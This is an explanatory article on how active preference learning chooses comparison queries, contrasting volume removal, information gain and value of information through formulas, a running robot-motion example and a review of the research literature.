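# Choosing preference queries by volume removal, information gain or value of information

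## What is the system trying to learn, and what is an answer worth?

In active preference learning, a computer system learns what a person wants by showing them two or more options, asking which is best, and using the answers so far to choose the next comparison. Engineers use this method in robotics and recommender systems, and it has older roots in decision analysis, the study of formal aids to difficult choices. People have limited patience for questions, so the system needs a rule for choosing them. Usually, it scores every candidate comparison and shows the one with the highest score.

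Decision theory provides a standard for such scores, called value of information, which is how much the answer is expected to improve what the system does. Most methods in robotics use a proxy that is easier to compute but measures only how much uncertainty an answer removes. Two common proxies are volume removal and information gain. Depending on the proxy, the highest-scoring comparison may teach the system nothing, be very hard to answer, or have no bearing on any decision.

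Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, describe a household robot that has to pick up plates from a kitchen table. It could keep close to obstacles or well away from them, move quickly or slowly, and take more or less care not to drop a plate. The right behaviour depends on the user, so the robot shows the user two motions, in simulation or with its own arm, and the user says which is better.

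The alternatives to comparisons have drawbacks. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) points out that people find it difficult to demonstrate the motion they want on an arm with many joints, or to say how much numerical reward a motion deserves. Even a competent demonstration can mislead, because people's preferences tend to differ from what they demonstrate (Bıyık, Anari and Sadigh, 2024, *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*). Comparisons avoid these problems but carry little information. *APReL* (Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh, 2021), a paper on a software library for this kind of learning, states that a two-way comparison yields at most one bit, which is the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. At that rate, twenty answers can single out one candidate among about a million, but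 only if every question splits the remaining candidates in half.

### Reward weights, queries and answers

Every motion has measurable features, such as its average speed or its smallest distance from an obstacle. The standard model rates a motion by a weighted sum of them:

R(ξ) = w · Φ(ξ) = w₁Φ₁(ξ) + w₂Φ₂(ξ) + …

Here ξ is the motion, Φ(ξ) is its list of features, and w is the list of reward weights, the unknown numbers that represent how much this person cares about each feature. The designer fixes the features in advance, so learning what the person wants means learning w. Researchers make this assumption largely because it keeps the calculations manageable. However, a person who cares about something missing from the list of features cannot convey it, no matter how many questions the system asks.

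A query is a set of two or more options from which the person picks the one they prefer. When a query has two options, only the difference between their features matters. If both clips keep the same distance from the table and differ only in speed, the answer gives direct information only about the speed weight.

People do not always pick the option that their own weights favour. The system therefore needs a choice model, the assumed probability of each answer given the person's reward weights. The most common one is the "noisily rational" or softmax model:

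P(person picks option k | w) = exp(β·R(k)) / Σⱼ exp(β·R(j))

The sum runs over all the options in the query. The rationality coefficient, β, sets how reliably the person picks the better option. If β is 1 and the query has two options, the person picks the better one 95% of the time when the rewards differ by 3, 73% when they differ by 1, and 52% when they differ by 0.1. Raising β to 5 increases the figure for a difference of 1 from 73% to 99%. At β = 0 every answer is random, and as β grows without limit the answers become noise-free, meaning the person always picks the better option.

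Multiplying all the weights in w by the same positive number doesn't change how the person ranks motions, so noise-free answers can't determine the length of w. Biyik and colleagues therefore restrict w to vectors of length 1 or less. Under the softmax model, length does matter, because doubling w has the same effect as doubling β. In Biyik and colleagues' formula, which has no separate β, a very short w describes a person who answers almost at random.

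### How answers change the belief

The belief is the system's current probability distribution over the reward weights. It begins as a prior, which the designer may make flat or build from demonstrations or data on other people. After each answer, the system applies Bayes' rule. It multiplies the probability of each candidate w by the probability that a person with those weights would have given that answer, then rescales the results so they add up to one.

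Suppose the speed weight is either +1 or −1, with equal probability, and two clips differ by one unit of speed. With β = 1, a user picks the faster clip with probability 0.73 if their weight is +1 and 0.27 if it is −1. If the user picks the faster clip, the probability of +1 rises from 0.5 to 0.73. A second such answer raises it to 0.88. Before rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1, the first answer cuts their total from 1 to 0.5, and volume removal is the expected size of that cut.

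With realistic features, w lies in a continuous space of several dimensions and the belief has no simple formula, so the system represents it as a set of sampled weight vectors. Biyik and colleagues draw these samples with an adaptive Metropolis algorithm, a random walk through the space of weights that visits more probable regions more often. To speed up the walk, they replace the softmax curve with a simpler one that equals 1 where the weights agree with the answer and falls off exponentially where they disagree. The system can then estimate any average over the belief by averaging over the samples. For instance, it predicts the answer to a query by computing the choice probabilities for each sampled w and taking their mean.

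Entropy measures how uncertain a belief is. For separate candidates with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

and the unit is the bit. Two equally probable candidates have an entropy of 1 bit, and four have 2 bits. Two candidates with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 have only 0.47 bits, because the system can already guess well. For continuous weights an integral replaces the sum. The result can then be negative, and only differences between entropies carry meaning. Information gain is the expected fall in entropy that an answer brings.

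Ideally, the system would plan the whole series of questions, choosing each one partly for how useful it makes later ones. But a plan for ten two-way comparisons has to specify a question for every possible sequence of earlier answers, which comes to 1,023 questions. Finding the best plan is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently for large problems. Most methods in this field therefore use greedy selection. The system asks the query with the best current score, updates its belief based on the answer, and scores the queries again.

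### The value of an answer

In much of the robotics work, the stated goal is to learn the reward function. Decision analysts start from the action the system will eventually take, and value an answer by how much it improves that action. The usual sources for this way of valuing evidence are Raiffa and Schlaifer's 1961 treatment of statistical decisions and Howard's 1966 paper on information value, in which he asks how much a building firm should pay a spy to learn the lowest rival bid.

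Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, applied Howard's measure to questions about a person's own preferences. They treated the person's utilities as unknown quantities with a known distribution, which a clinic could estimate from its records of earlier patients. Their example was prenatal diagnosis. A patient can have no test or one of two tests that differ in accuracy and risk of miscarriage, and more than 70 outcomes could follow. Few patients would be willing to answer questions about all of them, so at each step the program asks the question whose answer has the highest value for the recommendation.

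The definition needs two quantities. Let U(a, w) be the utility of action a to a person with reward weights w, and let b be the current belief. If the system has to act now, the best it can expect is

V(b) = maxₐ E[U(a, w)]

where the average runs over the belief b. If it first asks query Q and receives answer r, its belief becomes bᵣ and the best it can expect becomes V(bᵣ). It does not know in advance which answer will come, so it weights each one by its probability. The value of information is the expected utility of the best action after the answer, minus that of the best action now:

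VOI(Q) = Σᵣ P(r)·V(bᵣ) − V(b)

*Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (Vendrov, Lu and colleagues, 2020) states it in this form for recommender systems, where the action is to recommend an item. The last term is the same for every query, so a system that only ranks queries can leave it out.

When utility is a weighted sum of features, the expected utility of an action is its features multiplied by the average reward weights, so the system's belief about the weights affects its choice of action only through that average. An answer can narrow the belief a great deal, and even shift the average, and still be worth nothing if the same action remains best whatever the person says. Braziunas and Boutilier (2005), in *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models*, observe that a system can often make a good decision, or even the optimal one, with large gaps in its knowledge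 of the person's utilities.

### A running example

A robot may move fast or carefully. Fast movement is worth +1 to 80% of users and −6 to the other 20%. Careful movement is worth 0 to everyone. Independently of this, half of users prefer lifts to ramps and half prefer ramps to lifts, but the building has neither. The robot does not know which kind of user it has, and it can put one of three queries:

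- Query S compares a clip of fast movement with a clip of careful movement.
- Query L compares a clip of the robot taking a lift with a clip of it taking a ramp.
- Query T shows two identical clips.

Answers to S and L are noise-free. If the robot asks nothing, its expected value is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−6) = −0.4 from moving fast and 0 from moving carefully. Its best action is to move carefully, so V(b) = 0.

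Query S separates the two kinds of user completely. With probability 0.8 the user picks the fast clip, and the robot moves fast and earns 1. With probability 0.2 the user picks the careful clip, and the robot moves carefully and earns 0. The average is 0.8, which is also the value of information.

The robot also learns something from query L, since either answer eliminates half of the candidate users. But the answer is unrelated to speed, so fast movement is still worth −0.4 on average, the robot still moves carefully, and the value of information is 0. L is a decision-irrelevant query, meaning that its answer changes the belief but not the action the system should take. Boutilier (2002) makes the general point in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* that a person's utility for an outcome has no bearing on the decision if that outcome cannot occur in the situation at hand.

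Query T is trivial because its two options have equal reward under any weights. The choice model therefore gives each answer a probability of one half for every kind of user. Bayes' rule multiplies every candidate's probability by that same half, and rescaling cancels it, so the answer leaves the belief unchanged.

| Query | Best action before the answer | Expected utility of the best action after it | Value of information |
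|---|---|---|---|
| S (fast or careful) | careful, worth 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| L (lift or ramp) | careful, worth 0 | 0 | 0 |
| T (identical clips) | careful, worth 0 | 0 | 0 |

The figures +1 and −6 belong to different people, and averaging them assumes a common scale. Boutilier acknowledges this difficulty and suggests that readers troubled by it treat utility as money. One kind of user would then pay 1 to have the robot move fast, and the other would pay 6 to prevent it. These amounts have to come from the prior, because a noise-free answer to S shows only which option is better.

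A rescaling that does no harm when the aim is to learn each user's ranking can still change both the decision and the value of asking. If a designer rescaled each user's speed weight separately to a size of 1, every user would rank the two motions as before. But fast movement would now seem to be worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average, so the robot would move fast without asking, and the value of S would drop from 0.8 to 0.2.

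### Why a free answer never has negative value

L and T have zero value, but no query can have a negative value. Informally, this is because the system can always ignore the answer and do what it would have done anyway. Skyrms gives a short proof in *The Value of Knowledge* and credits it to a 1967 note by the statistician I. J. Good. He also traces the idea back to Savage's 1954 work and to two manuscript pages that Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s.

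For each answer r and action a, let g(r, a) be the part of a's expected utility that comes from cases in which the user gives answer r. A system that acts now must choose one action for all answers and gets maxₐ Σᵣ g(r, a). A system that asks first can choose a different action after each answer and gets Σᵣ maxₐ g(r, a). The second quantity is at least as large as the first, because the best action without asking is still available after every answer. It is strictly larger unless one action is best after every possible answer. For query S, fast movement contributes 0.8 if the user picks the fast clip and −1.2 if the user picks the careful one, while careful movement contributes 0 in both cases. Acting now yields the larger of 0.8 − 1.2 and 0, which is 0. Asking first yields 0.8, because the robot moves fast only if the user picks the fast clip.

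The value of S also depends on how sure the robot already is. Let p be the probability that the user likes fast movement. The expected utility of moving fast is p − 6(1 − p), or 7p − 6, which exceeds 0 only when p is above 6/7, about 0.86. Below that point, the robot would move carefully if it didn't ask, and S is worth p. Above it, the robot would move fast if it didn't ask, and S is worth 6(1 − p), the expected loss it avoids in case the user dislikes speed. The value peaks at 6/7, where the two actions have equal expected utility, and falls to zero when the robot is certain either way.

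The proof depends on several assumptions that Skyrms makes explicit. The system must update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best action, and must expect to do so. Asking must not alter the situation, as lighting a match to check that it is dry would. The system must also represent its beliefs with a single probability distribution. According to the philosophical paper *Can free evidence be bad?*, Good's theorem does not carry over to agents with imprecise beliefs. Finally, the answer must be free. When a question takes the person time or effort, Boutilier counts it as worthwhile only if its value of information exceeds that burden.

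The choice model is the most fragile assumption for preference queries, because the guarantee applies only to the result the system itself expects. Suppose users answer S wrongly 45% of the time, but the robot treats every answer as noise-free. It then moves fast for 55% of the users who like speed and 45% of those who hate it, so the average result is 0.8 × 0.55 − 6 × 0.2 × 0.45 = −0.10, which is worse than never asking. A robot that used the correct error rate would calculate that no answer to S justifies moving fast, so it would keep moving carefully and lose nothing.

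Value of information is highest for S and zero for L and T. Volume removal and information gain rank the queries differently from value of information and from each other, because both depend only on the belief and not on the actions available to the robot.

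## Why can volume removal favour a query that teaches nothing?

Volume removal comes from active learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program chooses which examples a person should label. Suppose a program is learning to sort emails, and one of a fixed set of sorting rules is exactly right. Each label eliminates the rules that contradict it, and the surviving rules form a set called the version space. An obvious strategy is to ask about an email on which the surviving rules divide evenly, since either label then eliminates half of them. *Diameter-Based Active Learning* (Tosh and Dasgupta, 2017) describes a family of methods that shrink the version space like this. Perhaps the most widely used is query-by-committee, which draws two surviving rules at random and asks for an email's label only if they disagree on it.

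Preferences fit the same scheme. Each candidate w is a rule, each query is an example, and the person's answer is the label. Let φ be the difference between the features of two motions. A noise-free answer shows which side of the plane w · φ = 0 the person's weights lie on, so every candidate on the other side is ruled out. Market researchers used this geometry before roboticists did. In the polyhedral method that Toubia, Hauser and Simester published in 2004, each choice a consumer makes between products removes part of the region of possible weights. The method is designed to find questions that split the remaining region evenly and cut across its longest direction.

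### The method in robotics

Sadigh and colleagues applied the idea to robot motions in 2017, using a simulated car. Sadigh's doctoral dissertation, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), describes the same method at greater length. Each query consists of a traffic scenario, with a starting position and the moves of a second car, and two ways of driving through it. Earlier methods mostly picked queries from a fixed or sampled list, but this one computes the scenario and both motions by searching for the combination with the highest score. The score is the smaller of the volumes that the two possible answers would remove.

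The paper's guarantee is also about volume. If sampling and search introduce no errors, greedy selection with three times as many questions as the best possible strategy removes at least 95% of the volume that strategy would remove. The guarantee does not establish that the system finds the right weights, and Sadigh warns that no strict claim of convergence is possible in general.

The simulations used an ideal user, who answered the queries using hidden weights on five features, such as speed, lane keeping and distance from the other car. The measure of success was the average cosine of the angle between the sampled weights and the true ones, which starts at 0 and reaches 1 when they point the same way. The method did significantly better than a version that drew scenarios at random and showed the best motion for each of two sampled weight vectors. It also did better than a version that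 searched a fixed set of queries. After 200 questions, the belief had settled close to the true weights. In a usability test, people tended to favour the driving style the system had learned for them, though most ended up with very similar weights.

These comparisons support choosing queries actively and computing them from scratch. They give little evidence on whether volume is the right thing to maximise, because neither alternative used a different score.

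### What the score measures

Let pᵣ be the probability that the system assigns to answer r before it asks. This is the average of the choice model over the belief:

pᵣ = E[P(r | w)]

Multiplying the probability of each w by P(r | w) therefore cuts the total from 1 to pᵣ before rescaling, so answer r removes a volume of 1 − pᵣ. An answer the system expected removes little, and a surprising one removes a lot. Weighting each volume by the probability of its answer gives the score:

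volume removal(Q) = Σᵣ pᵣ(1 − pᵣ) = 1 − Σᵣ pᵣ²

With two options and a probability p of choosing the first, the expected volume removed is 2p(1 − p), which is highest at p = ½. The score in the 2017 paper is the smaller of p and 1 − p, which also peaks at ½ and falls as the split becomes less even. Sadigh shows that maximising either quantity selects the same query.

If two people are drawn independently from the belief and asked the query, the chance that they give the same answer is Σᵣ pᵣ², so volume removal is the chance that their answers differ. A difference contributes equally to the score whether the two people want different things or are both guessing.

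In Sadigh and colleagues' setup, volume removal gives every two-way comparison the same score for the first question, whether or not the comparison is informative. The starting belief is spread evenly over all weight vectors of length 1 or less, so each vector has an equally probable opposite with the choice probabilities swapped. Under the softmax model, every comparison therefore has a predicted split of exactly 50:50.

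### Why identical options reach the maximum

The score of a query with K options cannot exceed 1 − 1/K. To see this, measure how far the predicted probabilities are from an even split:

Σᵣ (pᵣ − 1/K)² = Σᵣ pᵣ² − 1/K

The left side is a sum of squares, so it is never negative, which means Σᵣ pᵣ² is at least 1/K and the score is at most 1 − 1/K. The score reaches that limit exactly when every answer has probability 1/K. If all K options are identical, the softmax model gives each of them a probability of 1/K for every possible w, so the averages are 1/K too. A trivial query therefore gets the highest possible score.

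Bıyık and colleagues proved this theorem in 2019, and it holds despite a slip in their printed proof. One step averages the squares of the choice probabilities over the belief, when it should square their averages, as the score does. Under the printed expression, a noise-free query that splits users evenly would score 0, but the same paper correctly counts such a query among the best-scoring ones.

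The running example has four kinds of user. The table shows their probabilities before each query and after one of its possible answers, without rescaling.

| Kind of user | Before | L: picks the lift | T: picks the first clip | S: picks the fast clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| likes speed, prefers lifts | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| likes speed, prefers ramps | 0.40 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| dislikes speed, prefers lifts | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 |
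| dislikes speed, prefers ramps | 0.10 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

Either answer to L eliminates two kinds of user and leaves the other two unchanged. Either answer to T halves every entry and eliminates nobody. In both cases the total falls to 0.5, so L and T both score 0.5. For S, the user picks the fast clip with probability 0.8, which removes 0.2, and the careful clip with probability 0.2, which removes 0.8, so S scores 0.32. Volume removal therefore ranks S, the only query with any value for the robot's decision, below L and T.

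The 2017 guarantee does not prevent this. A robot that asked T twenty times would remove more than 99.999% of the volume, as much as any twenty two-way comparisons can remove. After rescaling, its belief would be the same as at the start.

### Why the method worked anyway

Sadigh and colleagues' car nevertheless learned its user's weights. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to a weak search. The score is a non-convex function of the two motions and has many peaks, so a search that climbs from a starting point often stops at a nearby peak where the motions differ. On this account, the method worked because the search did not find the highest-scoring query, and a better optimiser could have produced worse questions.

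Ties probably matter too. When motions can vary in several features, there are often comparisons between quite different motions that also have an even predicted split. These score 0.5, the same as identical clips, so the search doesn't favour identical clips over them. T outscores only queries with an uneven split, such as S.

The implementation may also have helped. The program in Sadigh's dissertation draws its samples with the simplified curve instead of the softmax curve. With identical clips, the simplified curve equals 1 for every w and either answer. If the program scores queries with the same curve, T removes nothing and ranks last. The theorem doesn't cover that case, because it applies to scores computed from the softmax model.

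Banning exact duplicates would not solve the problem, because the predicted split between any two nearly identical motions is nearly even. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a robot that considers all speeds from 0 to 10 metres per second equally likely to be the user's favourite. It asks whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1 in order to divide that range in half. A perfectly reliable answer would eliminate half the range, but few people could tell the two motions apart.

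One remedy is to let people answer "About Equal". In the choice model that Bıyık and colleagues use for this, a number δ sets how large a difference in reward must be before people notice it:

P(first) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + R(second) − R(first)))

P(about equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) · P(first) · P(second)

P(second) is the same as P(first) with the two rewards swapped. At δ = 1, the value used in the experiments, people who see identical clips answer "About Equal" 46% of the time and pick each clip 27% of the time. T now scores 0.64, and the maximum with three possible answers is 2/3, or about 0.67. An informative query can score higher than T. For example, if half of users think the first clip is better by 1.3 units and the other half think it is worse by 1.3, each answer has a probability of about one third and the query scores 0.67. In the simulations, volume removal learned faster when "About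 Equal" was an option.

The repair is only partial, however. Suppose that half of users strongly prefer the first clip and half strongly prefer the second, so that nobody answers "About Equal". This query identifies which half the user belongs to, yet it scores only 0.50, well below T. Adding the "About Equal" option raises the scores of queries that some people will find hard to decide. The repair also depends on δ. If δ is ln 2, or about 0.69, people who see identical clips give each of the three answers a third of the time, and T again gets the maximum score.

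### When an even split is useful, and when it is not enough

Volume removal is sound when people answer reliably and the two motions really differ. Each candidate w then determines the answer with certainty, so pᵣ is the share of the belief that remains after answer r. A score of 0.5 means that half of the belief is removed whichever answer the person gives, and no two-way comparison can guarantee more. The score is misleading for T because it counts probability lost through random answers as if candidates had been eliminated.

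Even when answers are noise-free, the remaining volume doesn't fully measure what the robot still has to learn. Suppose the weights on speed and on distance from obstacles each lie between 0 and 1, measured against a third feature whose weight is known. The robot can ask whether one of these weights exceeds a given level by trading that feature off against the third. Ten evenly split questions about speed leave a strip 1/1024 wide and 1 long. Five about speed and five about distance leave a square with sides of 1/32. Both regions have about 0.1% of the original area, and every question scored 0.5. But the strip still includes people who care a great deal about obstacles and people who don't care at all, while everyone in the square wants nearly the same thing. The polyhedral method avoids such strips by cutting the region across its longest direction.

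Tosh and Dasgupta argue that what matters is how much the remaining candidates differ from each other. They define the distance between two classifiers as the share of data points that the two label differently. For preferences, this is the share of comparisons for which two weight vectors predict different answers. The diameter of a set of candidates is the largest distance between any two of them, so it is also the worst error the system could make by adopting one of them. The average diameter is the expected distance between two candidates drawn at random.

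An example in their appendix shows how these measures differ from volume. Translated into preferences, it has 64 equally common kinds of user, each of whom cares about just one of 64 features. If feature differences point in every direction equally often, any two kinds disagree on half of all comparisons. A question that eliminates 32 kinds halves the volume but lowers the average diameter only from 0.492 to 0.484. After five such questions, two kinds remain and the volume is 3% of its original size, but the diameter is unchanged because those two kinds still disagree on half of all comparisons.

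Diameter alone would be a poor score, because the five questions were good ones and a sixth would identify the user. Tosh and Dasgupta also note that diameter cannot, in general, be reduced at a steady rate. Their algorithm therefore combines volume and diameter, multiplying the average diameter of the surviving candidates by the square of the survivors' share of the belief. This product is the expected distance between two candidates drawn from the belief, with the distance counted as zero unless both survive the answer. The algorithm picks the query for which the worse of the two answers leaves the smallest product. With noise-free answers, volume removal is the chance that an answer separates two random candidates, and the new rule gives more weight to separating candidates who disagree often. Tosh and Dasgupta tested it only on classification tasks with noise-free labels, where they report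 good performance on average diameter.

In the running example, the query the rule picks depends on which comparisons count towards the distance. If only the choice between fast and careful movement counts, two randomly drawn users disagree with probability 0.32. S removes that disagreement completely, while L leaves a total of 0.5² × 0.32 = 0.08, so the rule picks S. But if the choice between lift and ramp counts equally, S leaves up to 0.16 and L leaves only 0.04, so the rule picks L, even though the building has neither a lift nor a ramp. The distance also ignores how much utility a wrong answer loses. Moving carefully for someone who likes speed loses 1 unit and moving fast for someone who hates it loses 6, but each counts as one wrong answer.

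## How does information gain tell an easy query from a hard one?

Information gain is high only when people with different weights would answer differently and each of them would answer reliably. It takes the total uncertainty about the answer and subtracts the part that comes from guessing. Volume removal doesn't subtract that part, so it gives a high score to a query with unpredictable answers even when the person is only guessing.

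The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed the score in 1956 for choosing between experiments. According to *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration*, he meant it for cases where the purpose is only to gain knowledge. The review *Optimal experimental design* (2024) adds that his original rationale did not come from decision theory, but that Bernardo gave the score a decision-theoretic justification in 1979. MacKay (1992), in *Information-based objective functions for active data selection*, discussed scores of this kind for programs that choose their own training data. He warned that they all assume the program's set of hypotheses is correct. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, found an easily computed form of the score and applied it to comparisons between pairs of items. Bıyık and colleagues applied the score to robot motions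 in 2019 as a fix for volume removal.

### Two ways to write the score

Let H(w) be the entropy of the belief before the query and H(w | r) its entropy after answer r. As before, pᵣ is the probability that the system assigns to answer r. Information gain is the expected fall in entropy:

IG(Q) = H(w) − Σᵣ pᵣ·H(w | r)

A single answer can make the robot less certain. In the first section's example, two picks of the faster clip raised the probability that the user likes speed to 0.88. If the user then picks the slower clip, the probability drops back to 0.73 and the entropy rises from 0.53 to 0.84 bits. But entropy never rises when averaged over all possible answers.

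This form is awkward to use directly because the system has to compute a new belief for every possible answer to every candidate query. Bıyık and colleagues' simulations search 500,000 two-way comparisons, which would mean a million updates for each question asked. The system would also have to estimate the entropy of each new belief, which Houlsby and colleagues point out is hard to do from samples without bias.

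A rearrangement avoids both problems. First, write the fall in entropy as a single average over all combinations of weights and answers:

IG(Q) = E[log₂ P(w | r) − log₂ P(w)]

Bayes' rule implies that P(w | r) / P(w) = P(r | w) / pᵣ. In words, an answer makes certain weights more probable by the same factor as those weights make the answer more probable. Substituting the second ratio for the first gives

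IG(Q) = E[log₂ P(r | w) − log₂ pᵣ] = H(r) − E[H(r | w)]

H(r) is the entropy of the answer as the system predicts it, and H(r | w) is the entropy of the answer from a person with weights w. The system can compute both over the two or three possible answers, using its current belief and the choice model. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) describes information gain as the expected fall in uncertainty about the outcome if someone revealed the unknown parameters. On average, the robot learns exactly as much about the weights from the answer as it would learn about the answer from the weights.

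Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, reads the first term as the robot's uncertainty about the answer and the second as the person's own uncertainty about it. A good query has a large first term and a small second one. The running example gives the following values for the two terms, in bits.

| Query | Robot's uncertainty, H(r) | Average user's uncertainty, E[H(r \| w)] | Information gain |
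|---|---|---|---|
| S (fast or careful) | 0.72 | 0 | 0.72 |
| L (lift or ramp) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| T (identical clips) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first form gives the same results. The belief over the four kinds of user starts with an entropy of 1.72 bits. Either answer to S leaves two equally probable kinds, with an entropy of 1 bit. Either answer to L leaves two kinds with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, with an entropy of 0.72 bits. An answer to T leaves the entropy at 1.72 bits.

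T therefore drops from joint first under volume removal to last. L still outranks S, even though S is the only query that can change what the robot does. T scores zero, and no query can score lower because information gain is never negative. Information gain is zero exactly when every w in the belief gives the same answer probabilities. Identical clips always meet that condition, so T stays at zero even with an "About Equal" option, whatever the value of δ.

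### Easy and hard queries in numbers

Suppose there are two equally probable kinds of user, and β is 1. In one query, the first kind of user thinks the first motion is better than the second by 0.2 in reward, and the other kind thinks it is worse by 0.2. In another query, the difference is 3. The robot predicts a 50:50 split for both queries, so its uncertainty about the answer is 1 bit each time, and volume removal scores both 0.5.

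The users' uncertainty is very different. With a difference of 0.2, each user picks the motion they prefer 55% of the time, so the entropy of their answer is 0.993 bits. Information gain is the remaining 0.007 bits. With a difference of 3, each user picks the better motion 95% of the time, the entropy of their answer is 0.28 bits, and information gain is 0.72 bits. The easy query is worth about a hundred times as much as the hard one. (Its score nearly matches that of S by coincidence. S loses information because 80% of users give the same answer, while this query loses it to mistakes.)

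A query can also be easy to answer but worthless. If both kinds of user think the first motion is better by 3, the answer doesn't help the robot tell them apart. The robot's uncertainty and the average user's uncertainty are both 0.28 bits, so the score is zero.

Between these extremes, a more reliable answer can make up for a less even split. One query might split users evenly, with a difference of 1 in either direction. On another, only one user in ten might prefer the first motion, but everyone answers without error. The first query scores higher on volume removal (0.5 against 0.18), but the second scores higher on information gain (0.47 bits against 0.16).

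The question of whether a user prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second illustrates the difference. As before, the robot considers all favourite speeds from 0 to 10 equally likely. Suppose also that the reward of a motion falls by 1 for each metre per second between its speed and the user's favourite. The robot can then divide users at 5 by asking about any two speeds equally far above and below it:

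| Question | Volume removal | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 4.9 or 5.1? | 0.5 | 0.007 |
| 4 or 6? | 0.5 | 0.42 |
| 1 or 9? | 0.5 | 0.76 |

A user whose favourite speed is 8 sees a difference in reward of only 0.2 between the first two speeds, but a difference of 6 between the last two. If everyone answered perfectly, all three questions would teach the robot the same thing. The wider questions do better because fewer users get them wrong. But a user whose favourite is 5.1 would still find it hard to choose between 1 and 9, which are almost equally bad. Information gain averages over the belief, so a query can score well even though some users will find it hard.

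The same effect determines which question is asked first in Sadigh and colleagues' setup, where volume removal gives every comparison the same score. The robot's uncertainty about the answer is 1 bit for every comparison, so information gain is highest where the users' uncertainty is lowest. It therefore selects pairs of motions whose features differ greatly, because most weight vectors turn those differences into large differences in reward.

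Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, stress that information gain favours easy questions without an extra term in the score, because a robot needs reliable answers to gain information. But "easy" here means only that the choice model predicts a reliable answer, which under the softmax model depends on the total difference in reward. Two long clips that differ in speed, height and distance from obstacles may take effort to compare even if one is much better overall. In their 2019 paper, Bıyık and colleagues tried a separate cost that favours queries in which one feature changes much more than the others, and they suggested that designers could also put a weight on the users' uncertainty.

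### Estimating the score from samples

With M weight vectors sampled from the belief, w₁ to w_M, the estimate is

IG(Q) ≈ (1/M) Σᵣ Σₘ P(r | wₘ) · log₂[ M·P(r | wₘ) / Σₙ P(r | wₙ) ]

The sum in the denominator, divided by M, is the average probability of answer r across the samples, which estimates pᵣ. The fraction is therefore the probability that a person with weights wₘ gives the answer, divided by the probability that a randomly drawn person does, and the logarithm converts that ratio to bits. The factor P(r | wₘ) weights each answer by how often this person would give it. The outer sums add the weighted terms over the answers and average them over the samples.

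For the two kinds of user who see a difference of 3, one sample of each is enough to calculate the information gain. Each user picks their preferred motion with probability 0.953, while the average probability of that choice across the two users is 0.5. The ratio is 1.91, and its base-2 logarithm is 0.93. The user makes a mistake with probability 0.047, which gives a ratio of 0.095 and a logarithm of −3.40. The weighted sum for either user is 0.953 × 0.93 − 0.047 × 3.40, or about 0.72 bits. Mistakes lower the sum because they shift the belief towards the wrong weights.

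Information gain is harder to estimate when an experiment has a continuous range of outcomes. The standard estimator described in *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators* (2017) simulates outcomes as well as parameters, and the paper derives a better one for discrete outcomes. A comparison has so few possible answers that the robot can sum over all of them. The estimate is slightly low on average, because a finite set of samples makes the predicted answer look less uncertain than it is. For a two-way query and 100 independent samples, the average shortfall is at most about 0.007 bits.

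Houlsby and colleagues avoid sampling with an approximate formula. They do not assume that reward is a weighted sum of features, but instead place a probability distribution directly over reward functions. In their choice model, people perceive the difference in reward with a normally distributed error. If the robot's belief about that difference is also normal, the score depends only on its mean and its standard deviation σ, measured in units of the perception error. When the mean is zero, the predicted split is even and the formula reduces to

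IG(Q) ≈ 1 − C / √(σ² + C²), where C ≈ 1.04

Information gain is about 0.02 bits when σ is 0.2 and about 0.67 bits when σ is 3. Among evenly split queries, the best is therefore the one whose difference in reward varies most across the belief.

### The subtraction matters more than the logarithm

Information gain avoids trivial queries because of the subtraction, not because it uses logarithms where volume removal uses squared probabilities. Without the subtraction, the score is just H(r), the entropy of the predicted answer. T then scores 1 bit, the maximum for a two-way query, so maximizing H(r) can select a trivial query, just as volume removal can.

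Houlsby and colleagues tested this kind of score, known as maximum entropy sampling, on classification tasks. It did poorly on an artificial dataset with a block of noisy examples on the boundary between two classes, because it doesn't account for how noisy each label is. It matched information gain on noise-free data and on many of the real datasets, which the researchers took as a sign that those real datasets contained little noise. Near-identical robot motions resemble the noisy block, since people's choices between them are close to random.

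Conversely, squared probabilities work if the subtraction is added. For a person with weights w, the counterpart of the volume removal score is 1 − Σᵣ P(r | w)², the chance that this person would give different answers if asked twice independently. Subtracting its average over the belief from volume removal gives

(1 − Σᵣ pᵣ²) − E[1 − Σᵣ P(r | w)²] = Σᵣ Var[P(r | w)]

The right side is the sum, over the answers, of the variance in each answer's probability across the belief. It is zero for identical clips because everyone has the same answer probabilities.

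| Query | Volume removal | Average within-user value | Corrected score | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T (identical clips) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Difference of ±0.2 | 0.50 | 0.495 | 0.005 | 0.007 |
| Difference of ±3 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| S (fast or careful) | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| L (lift or ramp) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |

The corrected score also ranks T last and the hard query just above it. The two corrected measures are not interchangeable, though. Information gain is almost equal for S and the query with a difference of 3, while the squared version is clearly higher for the query with a difference of 3, because the logarithm in information gain gives more weight to uneven splits with reliable answers.

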